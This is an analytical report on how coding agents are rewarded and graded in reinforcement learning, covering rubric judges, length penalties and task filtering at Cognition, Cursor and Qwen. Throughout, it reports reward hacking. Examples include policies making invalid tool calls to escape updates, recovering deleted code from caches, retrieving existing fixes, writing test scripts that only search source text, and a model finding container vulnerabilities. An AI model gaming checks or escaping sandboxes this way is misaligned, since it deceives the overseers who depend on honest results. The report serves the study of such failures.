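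Raghavendra and colleagues looked at such disagreements in a subset of 100 tasks. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as redundant, mistaken or too prescriptive. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so the split is best treated as a rough estimate. A human review of even a few dozen cases would have been more informative.

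Some criteria are too narrow. A rubric for an issue in the Django web framework limits changes to one method "between lines 1218–1230" of a file. The official human fixes, which pass the tests by definition, average only 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics and repeatedly lose points for where they make their edits. A judge that penalizes the reference solution for this reason will also penalize other correct solutions.

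Raghavendra and colleagues have not used their rubrics as a reward in reinforcement learning. They found that a rubric costs about 25 cents to write and a third of a cent to use for grading each patch, and such cheap reuse would suit training on many attempts at the same task. But selecting among finished patches is an easier test than training, because the rubric has never influenced the agent that wrote the 16 patches. In training, each update makes whatever the judge overrates more common.

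Selecting among candidate patches already produces a mild version of this problem, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad patch with a very high score. Shum and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than 5,000 rollouts could choose worse patches as the number of candidates grew. *Whether or Where?* (2026) traces such declines to errors at the top of a judge's score range. In its tests on a reward-model benchmark, the declines were concentrated in code generation. When Kadam used an analyser-weighted score to select among samples from two Gemma models, correctness on hidden tests fell as the number of samples grew.

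Agentic Rubrics outperformed the other methods with up to 16 candidates, the largest number in the study. In training, it would score thousands of attempts by a policy that changes in response to the scores. If the rubrics consistently give higher scores to small, local edits, the policy could learn to avoid larger changes even when a bug requires them.

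## Cognition's SWE models: tests, rubrics and an agent that tries the product

Cognition was already training with rubrics when Scale AI tested them on finished patches. In October 2025, the company released SWE-1.5, a coding model with hundreds of billions of parameters, built by training an open model further with reinforcement learning. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes three graders: conventional tests for correctness, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that tries the finished feature in a web browser. Many training tasks used all three.

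### What the rubrics and the browser agent were for

Teo and colleagues argue that a model rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to write good code. They blame this for "AI slop", code that is too long and full of needless try-catch blocks, which intercept errors so that the program doesn't crash. A reward that ignores verbosity doesn't directly encourage it, but a needless try-catch block can turn a crash into a wrong answer that a loose test accepts, as in the rollout that returned 28 February.

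Suppose the task is to add a button that exports a filtered list of invoices as a spreadsheet. A test can call the export function with three invoices and compare the resulting file with the expected one. A rubric can cover whether the patch reuses the project's existing date formatter or adds a second one. The browser agent opens the page, sets a filter, clicks the button and checks the download. It might find that the button exports every invoice regardless of the filter, because the page passes the wrong list to a working export function. Such an agent can also make mistakes, for instance by clicking before the page has loaded and then failing a feature that works. Alibaba's Qwen team also uses a judge that operates a browser, for web pages.

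Teo and colleagues say that the three graders usually complement each other well. They give no formula for combining them, so it is unclear whether a patch that failed its tests could still receive some reward for tidy code.

Cognition protected its graders from reward hacking with a process it calls *reward hardening*, in which human experts look for ways to get past a grader without doing the task properly. Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of this exposed many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced false positives, but they give no figures and say the method needs more research. Closing gaps can also make a test too strict, and an expert who only looks for cheats won't notice that a correct solution now fails.

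Teo and colleagues don't compare SWE-1.5 with a model trained on tests alone, so it is unknown how much the rubrics and the browser agent improved it. They describe the training as relatively small in scale and expect stronger effects on code quality in later models. They also relied heavily on their own engineers' daily use of the model to tune it for user experience, which they say general-purpose reward functions could not do. The gap between the reward and users' experience became much more visible in the next version.

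### Excessive checking in SWE-1.6

Cognition released a preview of SWE-1.6 in March 2026. It used the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5, but better infrastructure had made about a hundred times as much computation available for reinforcement learning. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The new model avoided writing unnecessary unit tests and documentation, and it explored the codebase before editing. But it also overthought problems, reasoned in loops and verified its work excessively.

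A rubric for code quality can penalise unnecessary unit tests because the agent leaves them as files in the patch, but running the same tests a fourth time leaves nothing there. This might explain why the model came to write fewer unnecessary tests while its excessive checking increased, although Baronio and colleagues don't say which part of the training got rid of the unnecessary tests.

They attribute the excessive self-verification to large-scale reinforcement learning. They do not say that a reward for self-verification caused it, and the three graders described for SWE-1.5 did not include one. A reward for success alone could be enough, since it indirectly encourages checking. A further check that finds nothing does not lower this reward, which ignores time and money, so the policy has no incentive to stop checking.

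Two other accounts fit this explanation. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's head of research, reports that during one SWE-1.6 training run the share of internal tasks solved rose from 52% to 68%, while the average number of thinking tokens rose from roughly 4,000 to 8,000. Outside Cognition, *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes training MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 tasks whose tests came from running existing code. The trained agent explored codebases more and verified its work in more varied ways. Neither result proves that the reward for success caused the extra checking in SWE-1.6, but together they reduce the need to explain it by a special reward for checking.

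The preview had other side effects that benchmarks don't measure. It took many turns, waited for slow commands to finish instead of running them in the background, and called tools one at a time when it could have called them in parallel. It also learned to search with terminal commands instead of the search tools Cognition had provided. Baronio and colleagues explain that terminal commands are more expressive and let the model solve tasks faster. But long commands made it harder for users to see what the agent was doing, and some users had to approve a new one every 10 to 20 seconds. These approvals didn't slow the agent in training, where it could run commands without waiting for a person.

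For the final version, released in April, Cognition repeated the post-training from scratch and added a length penalty, which lowers the reward for unnecessarily long rollouts. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that the penalty directly reduced overthinking and looping and indirectly encouraged parallel tool calls. They also report that the model relied less on the terminal, and describe the penalty as one of several contributing factors. Cursor also penalises length when training its Composer models.

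Choudhury and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see what that part does. With the penalty, the number of turns stayed flat during training, and the share of tasks solved was similar to the share without it. Most of the additional turns taken without the penalty apparently contributed little to success, at least on the tasks in that experiment. This is Cognition's most direct evidence on any part of its reward, but it concerns turns in general. Choudhury and colleagues don't report separately how often the final model checked its own work.

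The problem returned in a different form in SWE-1.7, which Cognition trained from another open model, Kimi K2.7, and released in July 2026. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, again used a length penalty, this time an alternating one meant to make the output concise without sacrificing correctness. They list careful exploration and concise reasoning among the tendencies the model acquired in training. When Cognition announced its next model, it acknowledged that SWE-1.7's thoroughness improved performance but that users found it tended to explore too much and overthink simple tasks.

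### Putting a price on each step

That next model was SWE-2, released in September 2026. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives its reward as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily cost counts at effort level $e$. Users can choose between medium, high and max effort, and a single training run covers all the levels.

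An invented example shows how this affects the value of an extra check. Suppose that $C$ is in dollars, that each check is a test run costing $0.20, and that $\lambda$ is 0.10 at medium effort and 0.02 at max effort. The cost of each check then lowers the reward by 0.02 at medium effort and by 0.004 at max effort. After editing the code, the agent has a 70% chance of success. One check would raise this to 78%, a second would raise it to 79%, and a third would add nothing.

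| Check | Gain in chance of success | Net gain without a penalty | Net gain at medium effort | Net gain at max effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | +0.080 | +0.060 | +0.076 |
| Second | 0.01 | +0.010 | −0.010 | +0.006 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.004 |

Without a penalty, the second check raises the expected reward and the third doesn't lower it. With a penalty, the policy should learn to stop after the first check at medium effort and after the second at max effort. The grader needs only the rollout's resource use and whether it succeeded, so it doesn't have to identify redundant checks or determine how many are appropriate.

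Cognition sets $\lambda$ at each effort level to the slope of the base model's Pareto frontier, the curve that shows the highest success rate available at each cost. If an extra dollar at medium effort raises the success rate by ten percentage points, then $\lambda$ is 0.10, and spending that dollar adds 0.10 to the reward for success but subtracts 0.10 for cost. The policy therefore gains little by making its rollouts generally longer or shorter. It can increase its reward by solving more tasks for the same money, or the same tasks for less. A larger $\lambda$ would push medium effort towards quick, less reliable attempts, and a smaller one would move it towards the behaviour of max effort.

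The penalty also applies to failures. If four medium-effort attempts at a task all fail, at costs of $1, $2, $3 and $4, their rewards run from −0.1 to −0.4, and the update favours the cheapest failure. This saves money on hopeless tasks but might teach the policy to stop too early on hard but solvable ones. A failure can outrank a success only if the success costs more than the failure by over $1/\lambda$, which is $10 at medium effort in this example.

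Among successful attempts at the same effort level, only cost affects the reward. Dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation would amplify small differences in cost, as it does with style scores. Since SWE-1.6, Cognition has compared each reward with a length-weighted baseline, which it says has made training more stable.

Cognition reports that on 100 tasks from FrontierCode, its own benchmark, SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps per task, while SWE-2 averaged 53 at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 with 58% fewer turns and an 81% lower average cost. Half of SWE-2's runs had reached a real edit by step 18, compared with step 48 for SWE-1.7.

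But SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Cognition had tripled the number of training environments. Any of these changes could have shortened the rollouts. Cognition attributes the largest savings to more focused exploration, which it credits to the model's greater intelligence. It says only that it believes the cost penalties helped. The SWE-1.6 ablation is better evidence that a penalty can limit the number of turns without much loss.

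The shorter rollouts still included checking. From internal use, Cognition reports that SWE-2 writes better end-to-end tests and runs programs to gather evidence instead of trusting their written descriptions. At high and max effort, it uses more complex verification on difficult tasks. This is what one would expect from a reward that lowers the score for every check but raises it for checks that prevent a failure. However, Cognition gives no figures on how often the model checks or how many faults it finds.

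Cognition released a successor, SWE-2.1, in November. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) explains that oscillations in rollout length had often destabilised earlier training runs. Reducing these oscillations allowed the company to train on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours.

### How FrontierCode turns many verdicts into one

A success value of 0 or 1 gives no partial credit, so a task with tests, a rubric and a browser agent needs a rule that combines their results into a single pass or fail. Quality above the required standard earns no extra reward, and extra work costs money, so training favors a policy that does only enough to pass. The definition of success therefore has to include everything the designers care about.

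Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode has a rule of this kind. Cognition does not present it as the grader for SWE-2, but it shows in detail how the company thinks layers should fit together. The benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting the patch, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. The benchmark also reports the share of patches that pass every blocker.

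The criteria use several kinds of grader:

| What the grader assesses | How it works |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests must pass on the patched code |
| Correct behaviour in open-ended tasks | A language model adapts the reference tests or the application code to the agent's implementation, and the tests must then pass |
| Damage to other code, build and style checks | Shell commands must finish without an error |
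| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
| Scope | The patch must stay within limits on files, size and sometimes location |
| Code quality | An LLM judge's score must reach a threshold |

Because code quality is graded against a threshold, a small difference between two judge scores matters only if the scores fall on opposite sides of it. This removes much of the noise that a continuous style score would add to training, but a patch close to the threshold can still pass or fail by chance. If the criterion is a blocker, a patch that fails this way scores 0.

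Requiring the agent's tests to fail on the original code is stricter than checking that the agent wrote tests. A test that only asserts that a result "is not None" would often pass on the broken code, so it wouldn't count. The requirement is more demanding for bug fixes than for new features. If the task is to add a function, almost any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there.

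A correct patch can fail a test because it uses a different function name or error message than the test expects. Cognition's tool mutagent addresses these false negatives by making small changes to the tests and then running them as usual. A language model chooses the changes but doesn't directly decide whether the code works. A change that goes too far could still hide a real fault.

One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent must add a function, LOG_WARNING, to a C++ project and use it for every warning message. The maintainer requires a single call for each multi-line message, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. Both approaches currently behave identically, so no test of the output could distinguish them. But Claude's version would split the message if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING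 sends its output. A maintainer could reasonably insist on fixing this, but if the blocker were used as a training reward, a working patch with this flaw would score the same as no patch at all.

### Quality control and the 81% figure

Lu and colleagues extended reward hardening into what they call a hack report. The task writer tries, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The writer then submits a correct solution that differs from the official one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. This second step checks for false negatives, which hardening against cheats can overlook. Cognition's agent Devin also looks for new ways to cheat.

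Rubrics need another check because they should also rank correct solutions sensibly, whereas a test can be judged on each solution separately. Lu and colleagues therefore compare scores within a group of solutions to the same task, which is also the comparison that matters in reinforcement learning. Each author must write four different solutions intended to have scores spread between 0 and 100%. Finally, a Cognition researcher reviews every task.

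A one-time search for loopholes is unlikely to be enough, because the policy keeps improving during training. For SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly hardened its verifiers using earlier checkpoints of the model. For SWE-2.1, Cognition had extensively tested the training containers for weaknesses and added an evaluation in which the model tried to break out. The model still found new vulnerabilities four times during training, and the system alerted the researchers each time.

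Lu and colleagues summarise their quality control as a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the same announcement, they report 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. Their definition of misclassification also includes false negatives, so it isn't clear exactly what fell by 81%. SWE-Bench Pro is also a fairly low bar, given how many broken tasks OpenAI found in it. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

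Version 1.1 of the benchmark gives 0 to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so it now includes a simple behaviour monitor as a gate. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes larger tasks with 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these measure thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change that the project adopted, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers had often found subtle faults in the adopted code, which suggests that graders built directly from project histories inherit quite a few mistakes.

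### How the models score on Cognition's own benchmark

The new version lowered every model's score, but by very different amounts. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of the old score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 20 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 52 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 40 |
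| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 60 |

SWE-2 lost more than half of its score on the new version and fell behind Grok 4.7. Its lead over Kimi K3, the model it started from, was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gains from training therefore seem to have carried over to harder tasks, and most of the drop probably reflects weaknesses that SWE-2 shared with its base model rather than tuning to the old version.

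SWE-2.1, also trained from Kimi K3, scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own benchmark, while Kimi K3.1, a newer version of the base model, scored 19.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which Cognition did not create, Kimi K3.1 led with 59.7% to SWE-2.1's 50.0%. SWE-2.1 still roughly doubled SWE-2's score there, so its progress wasn't limited to Cognition's benchmark.

That could mean that the training teaches what maintainers want, which other benchmarks fail to measure. It could also be that the training tasks and the benchmark reflect the same people's preferences. The five contractors whom Baronio and colleagues thank for their work on data and tooling for SWE-1.6 are all listed among FrontierCode's outstanding external contributors. A model trained to their standards would have an advantage on the benchmark even if other maintainers wanted something different. An independent comparison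 would help, but Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition's leaderboard.

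## Cursor's Composer models: rewards for style and penalties for length

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also penalizes each step the agent takes during training. Its model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor's penalty grows more slowly as a rollout gets longer, so running one more test adds less to the penalty late in a long session than early in a short one. SWE-2's penalty, by contrast, rises linearly with cost. Cursor also rewards coding style and good communication directly.

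### A reward with many small parts

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reward depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and in line with software engineering principles. Cursor adds auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of the editor's tools. One penalty applies when the agent leaves items it created on a to-do list unfinished. Hidden tests would not detect this, but an abandoned list can mislead a user who relies on it to follow a long session.

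The agent can avoid that penalty by finishing the items, ticking them off without doing them, or never making a list. The last is the easiest, and Cursor doesn't report which the policy learned.

Cursor hasn't disclosed the weights, or whether a patch has to pass its tests before style counts, so outsiders can't tell whether a well-written patch that fails could score higher than a badly written one that passes. Cursor also doesn't say what produces the style score. An LLM judge is a reasonable guess, because the company uses written rubrics to evaluate code quality in finished models, but a conventional analyser could do part of the job. A judge would introduce both noise and consistent biases, and Cursor's choice not to divide by the standard deviation limits only the noise.

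### Reasoning in comments and work in the terminal

Cursor watches the policy for new behaviors during training and occasionally adds a reward to counter one. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives two examples. The policy started leaving long chains of thought in code comments, and it tended to stop using any tool but the terminal.

A chain of thought is text in which a model reasons its way to an answer. Models normally write it in a separate thinking section, but if they write it in code comments, it becomes part of the project. The leap-year fix from the first section might then be two lines of code under thirty lines of comments about whether 1900 was a leap year, and the next developer would have to read or delete those comments.

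Cursor doesn't explain the comments, but one possible explanation is its length penalty, which counts thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately, each with its own weight. The agent edits files through tool calls, so the text of a comment should count as tool-call tokens. If thinking tokens had the higher weight, the same reasoning would be penalized less in a comment. But Cursor doesn't say which weight was higher, or whether the penalty was already in use when the comments appeared.

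The comments could also have helped the model write correct code. A language model writes code one token at a time, so reasoning placed just above a difficult function may make the function more likely to work. If so, a reward for correctness would be enough to reinforce the comments. They may instead have been reinforced because they happened to occur in successful rollouts. A style score that favoured well-documented code would also have reinforced them.

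Two experiments could distinguish some of these explanations, but Cursor reports neither. If the length penalty caused the comments, training without it should make them rarer. If the comments helped the policy write correct code, suppressing them should lower the success rate, unless the reasoning moves back to the thinking section.

The terminal habit is easier to understand. Composer 2 has dedicated tools for reading, editing and searching files, but shell commands can do most of the same work. Cursor's length penalty may also have encouraged the habit, since it counts tool calls and turns, and a single line of shell can combine five operations into one call. Cognition's SWE-1.6 preview developed the same habit.

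Adding a reward to correct each new habit works only after somebody has noticed the habit, and it leaves the cause in place. A model penalized for long comments, for example, could move its reasoning into a scratch file. Cursor can instead change the training environment. In some environments it removes certain tools to make the model easier to steer, or checks the arguments of tool calls more strictly than the product does.

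### Loopholes in rewards from live users

Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor deploys a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, and has an updated version ready about five hours later. When Cursor used this method to improve Composer 1.5, a live comparison found that the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether a developer keeps an edit is a crude measure of quality, but it reflects aspects of quality that hidden tests miss.

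This training produced two unwanted habits, and Jackson and colleagues trace both to details of the grader. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training makes ordinary failures less likely, but a discarded example causes no update. Over many hard tasks, invalid calls therefore gain some of the probability that ordinary failures lose. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

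Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Nothing in the reward pushed it back toward editing, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so each of these responses could look like good communication on its own, and an LLM judge that scored single sessions might have rewarded them.

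Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score, though they don't say that Composer did so. Anyone who bases a style reward on conventional analysers has to account for this behaviour.

Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because people who need working code won't accept a trick. Users do reject tricks, but both of these habits still arose in live training because of faults in how Cursor converted sessions into rewards, a step users don't see.

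### A penalty that flattens out

The length penalty in *Composer 2 Technical Report* is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ are constants that set the shape of the curve. The quantity $x$ is a weighted combination of six things: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in the tools' output, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. With $q = 0$ the formula reduces to $C(x) = x$, a straight line. With a positive $q$ the curve still rises, but its slope, $(1+kx)^{-q}$, falls as $x$ grows.

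In this illustration, $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, a short round of self-testing adds 1 to $x$, and the grader gives 1 for success and subtracts $0.1\,C(x)$. The last column of the table shows how much a round of testing must raise the chance of success to offset the penalty it adds.

| Round of self-testing | $x$ before and after | Added penalty $C$ | Gain in success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, on an easy task | 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 8.3 points |
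| Short, on a long task | 10 to 11 | 0.30 | 3.0 points |
| Longer, on a long task | 10 to 13 | 0.85 | 8.5 points |

On an easy task where the agent is 95% likely to be right, testing can raise the chance of success by at most 5 percentage points, so the policy should learn to submit without it. On the long task, the same round of testing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from, say, 60% to 64%. Cursor reasons that users notice each extra bit of effort more on a task that needs only a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds.

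Tests on a large project often take more commands and print more output, and tool output counts towards $x$. In the third row, a round of testing three times as large adds slightly more penalty on the long task than the short round adds on the easy one, so the flatter curve may not keep the penalty for thorough testing low where it matters most. An agent could reduce the penalty by running only the relevant tests or printing only the failures.

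The penalty's slope also depends on how long the rollout already is, regardless of the task's difficulty. An agent that has wasted ten units on an easy bug gets the same reduced penalty for its next step as one that needed ten units for a hard bug. A longer rollout still gets a larger total penalty, so a shorter correct attempt at the same task scores higher. But the penalty does less than a linear one would to stop an agent that is already making no progress.

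Cursor reports that such penalties lead to efficient behaviour, such as making several tool calls in parallel. It is less clear that effort adapts to the task as intended. According to Cursor, its next model, Composer 2.5, averaged 37 steps per task on version 3.1 of CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, and 41 on version 4.0, which added long-horizon problems. That is an increase of about a tenth. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort went from 66 steps to 85, an increase of more than a quarter. The length penalty could be one reason for Composer's smaller increase, but a model will also stop early if it wrongly treats a hard task as finished.

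### Feedback at one point in the rollout

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, uses the same base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says the recipe is largely the same as Composer 2's. The main change to the training signal is what Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls targeted textual feedback.

This method addresses a weakness of scoring a rollout only once, at the end. A rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and carries on with hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Every token shares the rollout's advantage, so training on a successful rollout makes even the mistaken call more likely. Subtracting a small penalty for the mistake lowers the advantage of the valid calls just as much.

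Cursor's method targets the message that contains the mistake. The training system inserts a short hint into the context at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and the same model computes new probabilities for the next token. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

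The gap between the two is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this kind of training, called on-policy distillation, uses rollouts from the student itself and compares the two distributions at each point the student reached. With the student's distribution first, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

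where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $v$. In an invented case with only two options, the student chooses the missing tool with probability 0.6 and a valid one with 0.4, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is 1.14. Once the student has moved to 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.02, and there is little left to correct. The hint is no longer there when people use the model, so the student has to learn to act as if it had read it.

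*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a research version of the idea. In the paper, the model sees feedback on its finished attempt and reassesses every token in it, which lowers the probability of the tokens it now disagrees with. Cursor's method is more selective and changes one turn at a time.

Cursor used text feedback for behaviours ranging from coding style to communication. It seems well suited to faults such as writing reasoning in code comments. A hint to keep comments short, placed just before the edit, would make a long comment less likely without discouraging the fix below it, whereas a low style score at the end would penalise both.

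This precision depends on finding the right turn and writing the hint, and Cursor doesn't say whether a fixed rule, a language model or a person does this. A language model could make the same kinds of errors here as it does when judging. A mistaken hint pushes the policy directly towards the wrong behaviour, and the method itself doesn't check that the hinted behaviour leads to a better result.

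Relying on local corrections alone also has a theoretical weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) constructs a two-step problem in which training on the local gap between student and teacher ends with an expected reward of 1/3, while training that accounts for the whole sequence reaches 2/5. The local update ignores how an early choice determines which situations come later. Cursor combines the text feedback with a reward for the full rollout, so the proof doesn't apply directly to Composer 2.5. A comparison of training with and without the hints would be more informative, but Cursor hasn't published one.

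Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the policy must rebuild it until the original tests pass. The policy found ways to recover what the agent had deleted. Once it worked out the format of a leftover type-checking cache and read a deleted function's signature from it, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. The resulting code may be good, so neither the tests nor a style judge that reads only the patch would detect the shortcut. Cursor found these cases with agents that monitor training, but doesn't say whether the monitors also lower the reward.

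### More self-testing in the Grok models

Composer 2.5 is still the newest Composer listed on Cursor's *Composer* page. The company's later models are called Grok and were developed with SpaceXAI. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the Cursor editor is now called Grok Build.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training environments that teach the model to recover from mistakes and verify its results. Engineers specify each problem and how to verify a solution, and groups of agents then build and test the environment. Cursor began to see more self-testing on longer rollouts with Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the next version checks its work more carefully, after a longer training run on harder tasks, many of which take hours.

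A flattening length penalty should produce more checking on longer tasks, but so should a plain reward for correctness once the tasks are hard enough for mistakes to be common. Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model. These announcements don't show which of these factors was responsible for the extra checking.

### Whether the code got better

The effects of the style rewards should show up in measurements of code quality. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain says that CursorBench covers code quality, efficiency and interaction as well as correctness, but he presents results for correctness. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a separate evaluation that uses rubrics to judge code and comments, and another that tests whether the model refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question. Its published results cover accuracy and efficiency but include no scores from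 these two evaluations.

The public leaderboard has the same gap. Epoch AI describes it as reporting a correctness score alongside cost, tokens and steps. Nate Schmidt, who maintains the benchmark at Cursor, says in Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* that his team looks at whether the model understood the request as well as whether its answer is right. Version 4.0 also added problems on adherence to a design, which is closer to what a maintainer means by quality. But these problems feed into the same overall score, so a model could improve its score without writing cleaner code.

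Jain reports that Cursor's live experiments catch cases in which the output satisfies a grader but feels worse to the developer. This is a good reason to keep running the experiments, but it also suggests that Cursor's graders don't measure some of what its users care about.

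## Qwen's graders for repository tasks and web pages

Alibaba's Qwen team has published more about its graders than Cursor or Cognition has. Its June 2026 paper, *The Verification Horizon*, includes the prompts of several judges, examples of faulty training tasks and comparisons of training runs with different graders. The team begins by arguing that coding agents now produce complex solutions without much difficulty, and that verifying those solutions reliably is the harder problem. This contradicts the ByteDance study, which held that checking work is easier than doing it.

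The Qwen team assesses a grader by three standards. A *scalable* grader can score a very large number of rollouts cheaply. A *faithful* one gives high scores to the work that people wanted, and a *robust* one stays faithful while the policy trains against it. A judge that agrees with human reviewers on 95% of the patches a policy writes today is fairly faithful, but it isn't robust if training teaches the policy to write more patches like the other 5%. Experienced engineers would do well on faithfulness and robustness, but they couldn't review nearly as many patches as training needs. The team regards meeting all three standards at once as the central challenge, and it builds a different grader for each kind of task.

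### Tests from pull requests

For repository tasks, the first layer is a set of tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how the Qwen team produces them in bulk. A language model splits each pull request into the fix and its tests. A building agent then installs the project in a container and writes a script that runs the tests, or writes a new test if the originals are hard to run on their own. The script must fail on the code before the fix and pass after it, and the agent can switch between the two versions and revise the script until it does. This loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

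The building agent sometimes cheats too, by writing a script that only searches the source files for a line of the official fix. Such a script fails before the fix and passes after it without running the program. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model read each script and reject any that doesn't execute the code. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished the unfixed and fixed versions in 85.0% of cases, but the script also passed this check in only 77.8%. The full pipeline produced 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories.

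Even a script that runs the code and distinguishes the two versions may be a poor grader. Pull requests often change more than the issue mentions, and tests for the extra changes also fail before the pull request and pass after it. *The Verification Horizon* cites a task whose entire description was "do-while loop". The task's tests also required support for a bitwise AND operator and a compound assignment operator, so an agent that implemented only a correct do-while loop would have failed.

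### A judge that reads the task

To find such tasks, the Qwen team uses an LLM judge to assess each task before any policy attempts it. The judge works as an agent inside the container, with access to the repository, the test script and the official fix. It rates on a four-grade scale whether the description is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt. It also judges whether the tests match the description, are stricter than it or are more lenient.

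The team gives other examples of bad tasks. One description referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. Another task asked for code to delete a dataset, but the test compared the program's message with text that contained a typo, so a correct solution had to reproduce the typo to pass. A third described a package that failed to import when an optional library was missing, but its tests checked unrelated plasma physics calculations.

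The judge agreed with human labels less closely on whether the tests matched the description than on whether the description was clear. That makes sense, because a judge can assess clarity by reading the description, but to find a mismatch it has to work out which reasonable solutions the tests would reject. An earlier quality judge that Chen and colleagues applied to their collection reached 78.72% accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark. At the same error rate, it would have misjudged about 170,000 tasks in the whole collection.

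These mistakes probably do less harm than those of a judge that scores patches. The task judge runs before training starts, on material the policy didn't write, so training can't teach the policy to exploit it. When the judge is wrong, it either discards a good task or accepts a bad one that adds noise. Strict filtering might cause a different problem, because real users often write three-word requests, and a policy trained only on clear descriptions gets little practice interpreting them.

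### Shortcuts that satisfy good tests

An agent can also pass well-matched tests by copying somebody else's fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model trained for coding, describes this as a recurring failure on repository tasks. The model's developers keep each project's history up to the starting commit and remove everything later, so that the container doesn't include the future fix.

The Qwen team also hardened its environments, then examined which shortcuts still worked. Rollouts that searched the project's history, altered the tests or the test set-up, or fitted the code to visible tests all passed less often than average. Rollouts in which the agent searched for and retrieved an existing solution made up only 4.32% of the total, but 72.34% of them passed, which the paper reports as 12.35% above the overall rate. Changes to the container can't fully prevent this, because the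 agent chooses to find and retrieve the solution during the session.

Training can quickly amplify a behaviour that appears in only 4% of rollouts. Suppose, as an invented example, that each update raises the odds of a shortcut by 1%. A shortcut that started in 4.32% of rollouts would appear in about 71% of them after 400 updates.

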